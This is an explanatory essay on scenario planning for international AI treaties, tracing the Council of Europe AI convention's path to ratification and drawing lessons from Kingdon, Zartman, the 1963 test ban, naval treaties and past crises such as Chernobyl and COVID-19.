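# Scenario planning for AI treaty negotiations: pathways, sequence and timing

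## What an AI treaty process is and what scenario planning can say about it

An AI treaty process is the series of steps by which governments turn a shared concern about artificial intelligence into rules that bind them under international law. It starts when someone puts the subject on an official agenda and, if governments reach an agreement, continues while they carry it out. Scenario planning means writing out several courses such a process could take and checking how one's plans would fare in each. American military analysts developed the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s.

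The first treaty devoted to AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024 and is meant to protect human rights and democratic government. It has little bearing on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, but it is the best example of how the stages of a treaty process follow one another and where they stall.

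### Treaties and their look-alikes

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". A "protocol" or a "pact" is therefore a treaty if the states meant to bind themselves in law, and a document headed "agreement" may not be one. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, which gives the other parties grounds to object and respond, but they may be unable to make it comply. The AI convention leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means the parties choose.

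In a political declaration, leaders or ministers state a common view or intention, and a government that later ignores it faces no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. One example is the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries including the United States and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. A voluntary accord is usually more specific. Its participants name practices they will follow but accept no legal duty to do so. Companies can also join, as sixteen AI developers did in Seoul in May 2024 when they promised to publish safety frameworks. A dialogue between officials commits them only to attending, though each side may come to understand the other's fears better.

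Most of what governments have agreed about AI falls short of a treaty. Wade Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study of the convention, cites a count by the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, of more than 1,300 AI policies worldwide, the vast majority non-binding. The OECD's AI Principles have the support of its 38 members, ten other states and the EU. Non-binding texts are quicker to agree, and a later treaty can borrow their definitions. A scenario that ends with two presidents "reaching an agreement on AI" leaves out something important if it does not say whether the agreement is a binding treaty.

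### From agenda to entry into force

A subject reaches the *agenda* when an organisation or a group of governments decides that it may deserve an agreement. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, reached that point in 2019, when its Committee of Ministers named AI a priority and set up a temporary committee to study whether a legal instrument was feasible. In December 2020, before anyone had negotiated a clause, the temporary committee published a study that favoured a new binding convention (hard law) over a non-binding text (soft law) or an update of older treaties. It then consulted outside groups and, at the end of 2021, published a list of possible elements for a legal instrument.

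A *negotiating mandate* authorises people to bargain, and a negotiation needs more than one. The Committee of Ministers instructed a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence to negotiate a binding text in June 2022, but each delegation also needed instructions from home. The European Commission, which spoke for the EU's member states, got its instructions only in November 2022. According to Hoxtell, who drew on interviews, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until then because the EU was still writing its own AI Act and did not want a treaty that conflicted with it. Negotiations began in earnest in spring 2023. That May, European leaders meeting in Reykjavík promised to finish the convention "as a priority" (Council of Europe, *Artificial intelligence*).

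Governments trade concessions during *drafting*. The Commission and the United States dominated this stage, and most delegations preferred a looser text if it meant more states could join. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry took part in the wider sessions, but governments kept them out of the group that wrote the text. The sharpest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and their contractors. The United States largely got its way, although the Commission won a clause obliging each party to declare how it will deal with private companies. On national security, the United States wanted broader coverage, but the Commission had no mandate to agree to it, and the final text leaves the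 subject out.

The United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines *adoption* as the formal act that fixes the form and content of the text. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. Changing the text afterwards is hard because every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

*Signature* began on 5 September 2024 in Vilnius. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing expresses a willingness to continue the process but does not yet bind the state to the treaty. The signatory must, however, refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The United States, under President Biden, signed on the first day. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced. A Council of Europe leaflet counts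 every member of the G7 among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature.

*Ratification* is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, usually after domestic approval. The EU's internal approval process began in June 2025, when the Commission sent its proposal to the member states' governments. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then ratified in Chișinău on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). No other party had ratified by late October, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatures and one ratification. Hoxtell thought it "highly unlikely" that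 the United States would ratify under President Trump.

*Entry into force* is the date from which a treaty legally binds its parties. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that threshold was met. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The signatories include fifteen member states, all outside the EU, among them Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the UK. The three must come from this group unless more member states sign. Four suitable ratifications in December 2026 would bring the convention into force on 1 April 2027. There was one ratification in the year after November 2025, when Hoxtell predicted that the convention would eventually collect enough, though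 he may still be right.

*Implementation* means turning the text into domestic law and practice. Each party must set up or designate an independent oversight body and report within two years to a Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of states that have joined. Compliance depends on those reports and on national authorities, with no inspections by other parties. The treaty gives parties so much discretion that their first declarations already differ. The EU will apply the convention's principles to private companies through the AI Act. Norway will also apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". A party can leave on roughly three months' notice.

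The stages do not always follow this order. Governments sometimes apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, and some begin legislating at home before they sign. A *framework convention* is designed to repeat the sequence. It sets general duties first and leaves specific limits to later protocols, each with its own negotiation and ratifications. The preamble of the AI convention allows for such additions but does not require them.

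### What a frontier AI treaty would have to add

The convention's exclusions made it easier to agree on. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns these excluded activities. A developer trains and tests a model for months before releasing it, may use it internally in the meantime, and may sell it to a military. Parties are still to exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks, including those that arise in research, but this modest duty does not limit what anyone may build.

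Some proposals for a frontier AI treaty would restrict conduct by capping the computing power that a developer may use to train one model, keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or prohibiting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Others would require governments to test models before release, register large data centres, or maintain an incident notification channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. A single treaty could include both kinds of measure.

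How demanding a commitment is depends largely on *verification*, the means by which parties check that others keep their word. A warning line needs little verification, because each side can tell whether the other answers. A cap on training needs much more. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could in principle find the buildings and count the chips, and many proposals rely on this. More efficient training methods would make detection harder by reducing the chips and electricity needed. Inspectors who can see enough to confirm a limit may also see commercial or military secrets, so a government could support the limit but refuse the inspection.

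Most of these proposals depend on the United States and China because companies in those two countries build the most capable models, and both governments regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. Each would fear losing ground to the other if it alone accepted a limit. A treaty that included neither would leave most frontier development unrestricted. The Council of Europe could make its treaty without China because a government that promises to respect rights in its own use of AI gives up little if China does not do the same. Hoxtell reports that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security partly so that states with poor human-rights records, such as China, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. They also saw the treaty as a possible tool in the rivalry with China. A treaty to restrain frontier development would need nearly the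 opposite design, with terms that both rivals could accept and check.

Several other states control parts of the chip supply chain, and middle powers (states with diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) can draft texts and host talks. There is disagreement about whether these states should wait for the United States and China or start without them.

### Scenarios, forecasts and plans

People use these three words loosely, but the differences matter for something as uncertain as a treaty. A *forecast* gives the probability of an outcome, usually by a date. "There is a 40 per cent chance that the Council of Europe convention enters into force before 2028" is a forecast (the number is invented), and many such statements together show how accurate the forecaster is. A *plan* sets out what somebody intends to do, such as the Council of Europe's effort to recruit Latin American and African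 signatories.

A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way events could go. In one scenario, Norway, Switzerland, Moldova and the UK ratify the convention in 2027, and it enters into force without the United States. The first Conference of the Parties then adopts reporting rules so demanding that Japan decides to stay out. This scenario is useful even if nobody expects it to happen, because it prompts the people planning recruitment to ask, before the rules of procedure are written, whether strict reporting and wide membership are compatible.

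A good scenario states its assumptions, so that a reader who rejects one knows which conclusions depend on it. It marks its *branch points*, the decisions or events after which the story could go more than one way, and explains why it follows the branch it does. It also names observable signs that would show an outsider which branch real events are following.

At the start of 2022, a planner working on the convention could have assumed that the EU would not bargain seriously until its own AI Act had taken shape. The observable sign was the Commission's mandate, which came in November. Coverage of private companies was a branch point because American negotiators said they could sign only if companies were outside the treaty by default. Including companies by default would probably have led to a treaty without the United States. A careful planner would also have included the American election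 of November 2024, two months after the signing. A scenario that ended with the signing in Vilnius would have got almost everything right but left out the reason the treaty was not in force two years later.

Scenarios mislead most easily by being vivid. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely. If a path to a treaty needs six things to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of completing the path is about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). Experts can be misled this way too. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although its outcome was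 a special case of the first group's.

The choice of scenarios can also mislead readers. A campaigner may write five paths that all end in a treaty, or a sceptic five that all end in cheating, but the number of paths to an outcome doesn't show how likely it is. People given three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Writers can also hide the hardest step in half a sentence, such as "the parties then agree on inspections", when reaching that agreement may be the whole difficulty.

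Planners can use scenarios, even unlikely ones, to identify preparations that would be useful on several paths. A tested method for counting chips, for example, would be useful whether talks followed a disaster or a summit. To estimate how likely any path is, planners need other evidence, such as how often comparable negotiations succeeded and how long they took.

In early December 2026, no treaty limited the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe convention needed four more ratifications to enter into force, and even then it would not limit that development. The United States and China had a dialogue on AI, and the UN had its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which had no mandate to draft a treaty.

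## How negotiators recognise and use a political window

A political window is a limited period in which an agreement that was out of reach becomes possible, though not certain. A trigger is an event, such as a crisis or a leaders' meeting, that starts or speeds up a negotiation. A trigger does not always open a window, because governments may have nothing ready to negotiate over, and a window can open without any dramatic event. Most writing on political windows draws on either John Kingdon, who studied how the US government made health and transport policy in the 1970s, or William Zartman, who studied attempts to end wars. Neither was writing about technology treaties, and some of their ideas apply to them better than others.

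### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon, an American political scientist, wanted to know why officials suddenly take up an idea that has been around for years. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) builds on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for a decision drift separately and come together partly by chance. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon explains that people often promote a solution for their own reasons, such as keeping a job or enlarging an office.

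Kingdon divided policymaking into three streams. The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials have come to see as problems they should solve, often because of public complaints or a major event. The *policy stream* contains the proposals that specialists develop and debate. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), the strongest proposals are well developed, technically workable and easy to put into practice. The *politics stream* contains elections, changes of government and the public mood. A window opens when all three streams line up, but someone still has to connect them. Kingdon called this person a policy entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who commits time and reputation to a proposal and attaches it to a problem while leaders are paying attention.

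Most of the preparation happens in the policy stream, where outsiders rarely notice it. Specialists circulate papers, draft bills that fail, and redraft them in response to criticism. Kingdon called this "softening up" and thought it often took years. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the solution may have to exist first because attention often shifts to another subject before officials can work out options from scratch. They add that many windows open, but most close before anyone uses them. Kingdon described policy entrepreneurs as "surfers waiting for the big wave". According to Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, this suggests that circumstances matter more than skill.

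Before anything is decided, an observer can look for signs in each stream that a window is opening. In the problem stream, officials begin to assign staff and money to a matter they used to accept as a fact of life. In the policy stream, fewer serious proposals remain, and specialists argue about the details of one text instead of what kind of text to write. In the politics stream, a new leader takes office or a powerful opponent leaves. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists several signs that a window is closing: the problem appears to be fixed, people conclude that nothing will come of the effort, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single alternative emerges. No single alternative has emerged yet on frontier AI, where proposals still range from a warning line between governments to a ban on superintelligence.

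Kingdon studied one government, but a treaty needs a window in several governments at once. If two rivals were each ready to negotiate in one year out of five (an invented figure), and their windows opened independently, the windows would coincide in only one year out of twenty-five. A shock that frightens both governments makes an overlap more likely, as does a continuing burden that both bear.

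### Zartman's ripeness

Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, asks the narrower question of when two enemies will agree to start serious negotiations, and sets two conditions. Both parties must believe that they are in a *mutually hurting stalemate*, a deadlock that neither can escape by escalating and that is painful to both, though not necessarily equally or for the same reasons. Both must also see a *way out*, which means that each thinks a negotiated settlement is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one, even if neither has a particular settlement in mind. A conflict that meets both conditions is ripe, but talks may still not start, and may fail if they do.

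A recent or approaching catastrophe helps because it sets a deadline or provides a lesson, but Zartman does not make it part of the definition. He compares the stalemate to a plateau that offers no relief, and the catastrophe to a precipice.

Ripeness depends on whether leaders feel stuck, however strong or weak the evidence that they are. In November 1989, FMLN guerrillas launched the largest offensive of El Salvador's civil war. They entered the main cities, including the capital, but did not set off a popular uprising, and the country's elite learned that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the UN mediator, thought serious negotiation became possible then because neither side could defeat the other.

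To judge ripeness in advance, an observer would compare what each side's leaders say about pain, deadlock and the burden of going on with casualty figures and other hard evidence. The observer would also watch for changes in whether leaders believe the other side would honour a deal. Zartman and de Soto, in *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, turned this into a five-step guide for mediators. Zartman cites Stephen Stedman's study of the talks that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, which found that the military leaders' view of the stalemate was crucial. Stedman also noted that a new leader may see a stalemate that a predecessor in the same circumstances did not.

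Pain can also harden resistance. During the hostage crisis of 1979–81, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iranian leaders took it as a reason to hold out. Zartman concedes that his theory does not show when a party will stop trying to break out of a stalemate and start looking for a settlement.

This theory is hard to apply to AI mainly because it relies on the parties feeling pain. The leading companies and governments expect to gain by continuing, and most of the harm they fear lies in the future. A government that expects its lead to grow is not in a stalemate. There is some precedent for acting on future harm. Zartman writes that the parties in South Africa negotiated between 1990 and 1994 because of an impending catastrophe rather than present casualties. The equivalent for AI would be leaders in both Washington and Beijing believing that neither country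 could get far enough ahead to be safe.

### The test ban of 1963

Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call the Partial Test Ban Treaty the first agreement negotiated to regulate the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Diplomats finished it in less than two weeks, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, so it is a natural model for people who hope a crisis will lead to a treaty.

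The preparation took much longer. Negotiations went on for more than eight years before the signing, according to the US Energy Department's information office, in OSTI's *August 5, 1963-President Kennedy's Nuclear Test Ban Treaty signed in Moscow, Russia*. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect explosions. Fallout had become a public worry by 1959, when radioactive deposits turned up in wheat and milk in the northern United States. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, both of which the Soviet Union rejected. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections. The other required no inspections and banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from a distance.

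In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. After thirteen days in which many people expected war, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. President Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Some of the messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive.

Both governments then returned to the test ban and at first sought a comprehensive one. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Americans asked for eight to ten and later came down to seven. The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified government history, explains the gap. American officials believed seismic signals alone could not distinguish many underground explosions from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. The Soviet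 government maintained that each country's own instruments were sufficient. By the spring of 1963 the talks had stalled, although the fear of the previous October was still fresh.

A smaller agreement came first. On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a memorandum establishing the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, which began operating on 30 August. The hotline required no inspections, Senate vote or concessions on weapons, and both governments had seen the need for it when their messages were slow to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis the previous October.

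Ten days before that signing, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He announced that American, British and Soviet representatives would meet in Moscow to discuss a test ban, and he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. For months beforehand, Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had pressed Kennedy to try again, and Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, had carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and urged the president to make a conciliatory speech. Both men come close to Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur.

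On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Western governments had long favoured this as their alternative to a full ban, according to ADST (2016). The Moscow talks opened on 15 July, and the delegates initialled a text on 25 July. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September (EBSCO, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*). It entered into force on 10 October, 66 days after signature and less than a year after the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

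The negotiators gave up a good deal to finish so quickly. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that excluding underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried the Soviet government. Khrushchev did not get the non-aggression pact he wanted alongside the treaty. The Americans gave up an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions and obtained a withdrawal clause. The negotiators did not wait for France or China, neither of which ever joined.

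Underground testing then became routine. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, argues that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to go on developing nuclear arms. A comprehensive ban followed only in 1996 and is still not in force. The limited ban also prohibited underground explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border. Documents in the Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) show that American officials identified Soviet "technical violations", but the two governments had a private understanding not to criticise each other in public. Still, the treaty reduced fallout, and according to the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, it helped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

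It is hard to say how much of this the Cuban crisis caused. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes a message predicting that he would use the treaty to isolate China. Both superpowers had also just completed large series of atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose from a halt than they would have had a year earlier. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to negotiate, but without the second draft from August 1962 they might have spent the summer of 1963 arguing about inspections.

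### The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22

No crisis preceded the Washington Naval Conference. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships that they could not comfortably afford. Japan's navy took up nearly a third of the national budget, Britain owed the United States large war debts, and Congress was reluctant to pay for the fleet it had authorised in 1916. A primary motive for signing the resulting treaty was to avoid a costly arms race, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS. Each government could have kept building, but the others would have done the same, a situation that fits Zartman's image of a plateau with no precipice in sight.

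Politicians still had to use the shared cost to start a negotiation. William Borah, an American senator, began campaigning for naval talks in December 1920, and the new Harding administration called a conference the following summer. At the opening session, on 12 November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes astonished the other delegations by naming the ships each navy should scrap. American officials had worked out the figures in secret. The Five-Power Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, set battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and stopped most battleship construction for ten years.

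Here too the negotiators left out what they could not settle, which was how many cruisers and submarines each navy could have. The navies then competed in cruisers instead. A further treaty in 1930 set some of the missing limits. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

The Five-Power Treaty took eighteen months to enter into force. Cost pushes governments towards an agreement more slowly than fear does, but the pressure lasts longer, so negotiators who rely on it have more time to write a text. Each government could instead cut its own programme and hope that its rivals do the same. The AI equivalent would be spending on chips and data centres that both the United States and China wanted to reduce but neither dared to reduce alone.

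### What a window cannot change

Weapons can be hard to count even when states want an agreement to limit them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, compares historical attempts at arms control, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern nuclear treaties, and groups the conditions for success under desirability and feasibility.

Whether governments want to limit a weapon depends on how useful it is and how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems, and usefulness usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear arsenals because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments keep to a limit mainly because they fear a rival will answer a violation in kind. They find that it makes little difference whether the agreement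 is legally binding.

Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether others can verify that they do, and how many states have to agree. A state can break a rule by accident. Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities early in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off target in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed.

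A crisis mainly affects how much leaders want a treaty, rather than how feasible it is. The Cuban crisis made two leaders want restraint, but it did not improve the seismographs needed to detect underground tests. The negotiators of 1963 avoided that problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban. An explosion in the atmosphere is a single act that other states can detect from abroad, and only three governments had to agree. Battleships also suited a treaty because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could observe.

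AI is a poor fit for these conditions. It has countless civilian uses, changes quickly and is hard to inspect, and governments do not agree on what counts as "AI". Lamberth and Scharre therefore expect a ban on all military AI to fail but think that limits on particular uses could work. They see an advantage in acting early, because armed forces find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet depend on. Governments have agreed in advance, for example, not to use blinding lasers or put nuclear weapons on the seabed. A window on AI could therefore close while leaders are still worried, because their armed forces have come to rely on the systems. But early rules can also fail to cover the way a weapon is later used. Before the First World War, governments prohibited gas only when projectiles released it, and in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

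These conditions come from a comparison of cases, and Lamberth and Scharre do not estimate how much each one matters. The conditions are more useful for choosing what to put in a treaty text than for calculating its chances of success.

### How often agreements included checks

The agreements that governments reached in past windows often had no way to check compliance. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database at Uppsala University, and sorted them into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks, and at the third, they only consult one another when a concern arises. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no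 oversight at all, more than at any other level.

Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires both sides to trust each other at a time when they feel highly vulnerable, and that such a window closed after the 1990s.

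The counts are informative, but the explanation goes well beyond them. The analysis is descriptive and came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026. It did not measure trust or vulnerability, and the database contains only agreements that governments reached, so it cannot show how often a promising moment led to nothing. Elsewhere, the article attributes durable verification to adversaries who feared cheating and had no other way to detect it, which sounds more like distrust.

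Some of the classification is also disputable. Wan and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, whereas Lamberth and Scharre note that the parties to the SALT treaties relied on their own intelligence. A different coder might have counted the 2006 treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia, which requires its parties to accept international inspections. Verification also continued through the decade with no new verified agreements, as inspectors kept working under the treaties of the 1990s.

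Wan and colleagues want governments to create a window for military AI instead of waiting for one. Their model is the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, which began in 2007. The participating states agreed on the goal before negotiations started, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so that no single government could block the text. They secured a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign it. A self-imposed deadline can hurry states that already want an agreement, but it gives other states little reason to join.

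### Seeing a window before it closes

Zartman argues that a researcher can identify a political window without knowing whether a treaty followed, because he defines ripeness by what the parties believe before they negotiate. He is responding to several scholars who object that people judge a moment ripe only afterwards, by whether it led to a treaty. He adds that some ripe moments pass without any talks.

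That answers the charge of circularity, but it helps a negotiator less than it seems to. Zartman accepts that his theory cannot predict when a ripe moment will arrive, and experienced people read the same situation differently. After visiting Belgrade in June 1991, James Baker, the US secretary of state, concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not yet feel enough urgency for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called that conclusion "a crucial misreading".

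Kingdon's streams are more exposed to the objection, because almost any decision can be described afterwards as a meeting of problem, policy and politics. Forecasters can address this by recording in advance which signs are present and which agreement they are expected to make possible, then counting the forecasts that fail. They should name the specific agreement, because a forecaster who saw a window for "a test ban" in January 1963 would have been wrong about the comprehensive ban and right about the limited one.

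The table lists signs that a negotiator could watch for and ways in which each can mislead.

| Sign | How it can deceive |
|---|---|
| Leaders on both sides say that neither can win, or that the cost of continuing is too high. | They may be trying to satisfy allies or voters. Zartman warns that a party may also enter talks to rest and rearm. |
| A crisis frightens both governments. | Fear may harden positions, as pressure did in Iran, or attention may move on before anyone has a text. |
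| One side makes a concession first, as Kennedy did when he halted atmospheric tests. | The concession may cost little. The United States had just finished a large series of such tests. |
| A government drops a long-held objection, as Khrushchev did in July 1963. | It may have a third country in mind, and its interest may fade once that purpose is served. |
| Specialists from rival states agree on a technical solution. | New evidence may undo it. Experts agreed on a detection system in 1958, and American test data soon cast doubt on it. |
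| The rivals conclude a small agreement, such as the hotline. | Leaders may treat it as a substitute for a larger one. |
| A new leader takes office or appoints a negotiator with real authority. | The leader may be unable to secure ratification, or may leave office first. |
| Both governments struggle to pay for the competition. | One may cut its spending alone, or its finances may recover. |

Several signs of a political window are better evidence than one, provided they have different causes. A single crisis can produce alarmed speeches, a new envoy and a burst of expert meetings within a month, and all three may end when the alarm fades. Actions that would be hard to reverse are harder to fake. For example, a government that tells its armed forces or leading companies to prepare for a limit has to overcome opposition at home before it knows whether the other side will agree.

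Waiting too long and starting too early can both damage the prospects for a treaty. Zartman observes that failure to seize a ripe moment can hasten its end, because the parties lose faith in a negotiated way out or regain hope of winning. Talks that start too early and collapse can discredit the proposal for the next attempt. Negotiators can limit both risks by preparing a smaller agreement alongside the one they want and by settling at home, before talks begin, what they are willing to drop.

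## Crises as openings for agreement

Kingdon and Zartman treat a crisis as one of several things that can open a political window. Some writers on AI go further and argue that governments will accept binding international rules only after something has gone badly wrong. If these writers are right, there is little point in working on a *preventive agreement*, made before a harm occurs, unless the work can be reused in a *reactive agreement*, made in response to one.

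### What a crisis is supposed to change

The fullest version of the argument is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House. It begins by explaining why governments are not making binding agreements now. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Most other governments care more about getting the technology than about restricting it. Regulators also have far less money than the companies. In 2023, Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major developers spend in a week.

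A crisis shortens the time leaders have to decide, so they reach for options that already exist. Ministries and companies that could normally block a decision are less able to, because delay is hard to defend, and power passes temporarily to a few officials or technical experts. Leaders who saw coordination with other governments as a burden start to see it as the solution. These changes can happen without leaders becoming any wiser, and they fade as attention moves elsewhere and the old interests regroup.

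Wilkinson and colleagues think four things decide whether lasting rules follow:

- People have to see the event as a shared international threat, and not as one company's mistake.
- Those who take charge need authority that others recognise.
- Some institution or legal procedure must already exist through which they can act.
- The main players' interests have to stay aligned after the emergency has passed.

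### Three crises and what they produced

Wilkinson and colleagues compare three past crises, using published work and interviews with crisis experts.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to international agreement on financial reforms. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate, and economists understood fairly well how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries already had most of the emergency powers they used. The G20 became the main forum for economic cooperation, and governments turned the Financial Stability Forum into a stronger Financial Stability Board. The Basel III standards raised the capital that banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks by how much damage their failure would do, and banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and higher capital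 requirements. Poorer countries also suffered from the crisis but had little say in the response.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had issued a fix for the flaw two months earlier. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web domain. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. The attack helped make clear that hospitals should be off limits, but UN experts had already begun writing norms for state conduct in cyberspace by 2015.

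COVID-19 failed to produce the cooperation that its scale and urgency should have prompted. Official counts put the deaths at more than seven million. The World Health Organization could not compel anyone to act, and governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and blamed one another. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but Wilkinson and colleagues complain that its guidance on matters such as fair access to vaccines is missing or non-binding.

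These cases give only limited support to the claim about *binding* rules. They suggest that crises produce binding law more readily within states than between them. Basel III has no legal force until each country writes it into its own regulations, and the Financial Stability Board cannot legally bind its members. WannaCry led to reforms within one country. Of the three crises, only COVID-19 led to a new global treaty text, which took more than five years, and Wilkinson and colleagues count that case as a failure.

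It is also hard to tell which of the four conditions matter, because the financial crisis met all of them and COVID-19 met almost none. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from the financial crisis that broad economic harm to all the major powers offers the best prospect of comprehensive rules. However, they take WannaCry to suggest that a narrow technical crisis is easier to coordinate on quickly. Both could be true, but a planner would then have to choose between quick agreement and comprehensive rules.

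### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is stronger evidence for the claim, although Wilkinson and colleagues mention it only briefly. A reactor at the Soviet power station exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. The first obliges a state to give early notice of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border, and the second sets out how states request and provide help. The notification convention entered into force a month later, on 27 October, partly because it needed the consent of just three states. The assistance convention followed in February 1987.

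Wilkinson and colleagues credit the Chernobyl disaster with forcing through conventions that Cold War tension had blocked, and they add that the IAEA gave governments a place to negotiate. The drafters could also work from non-binding guidelines that the agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reportable accidents in 1985.

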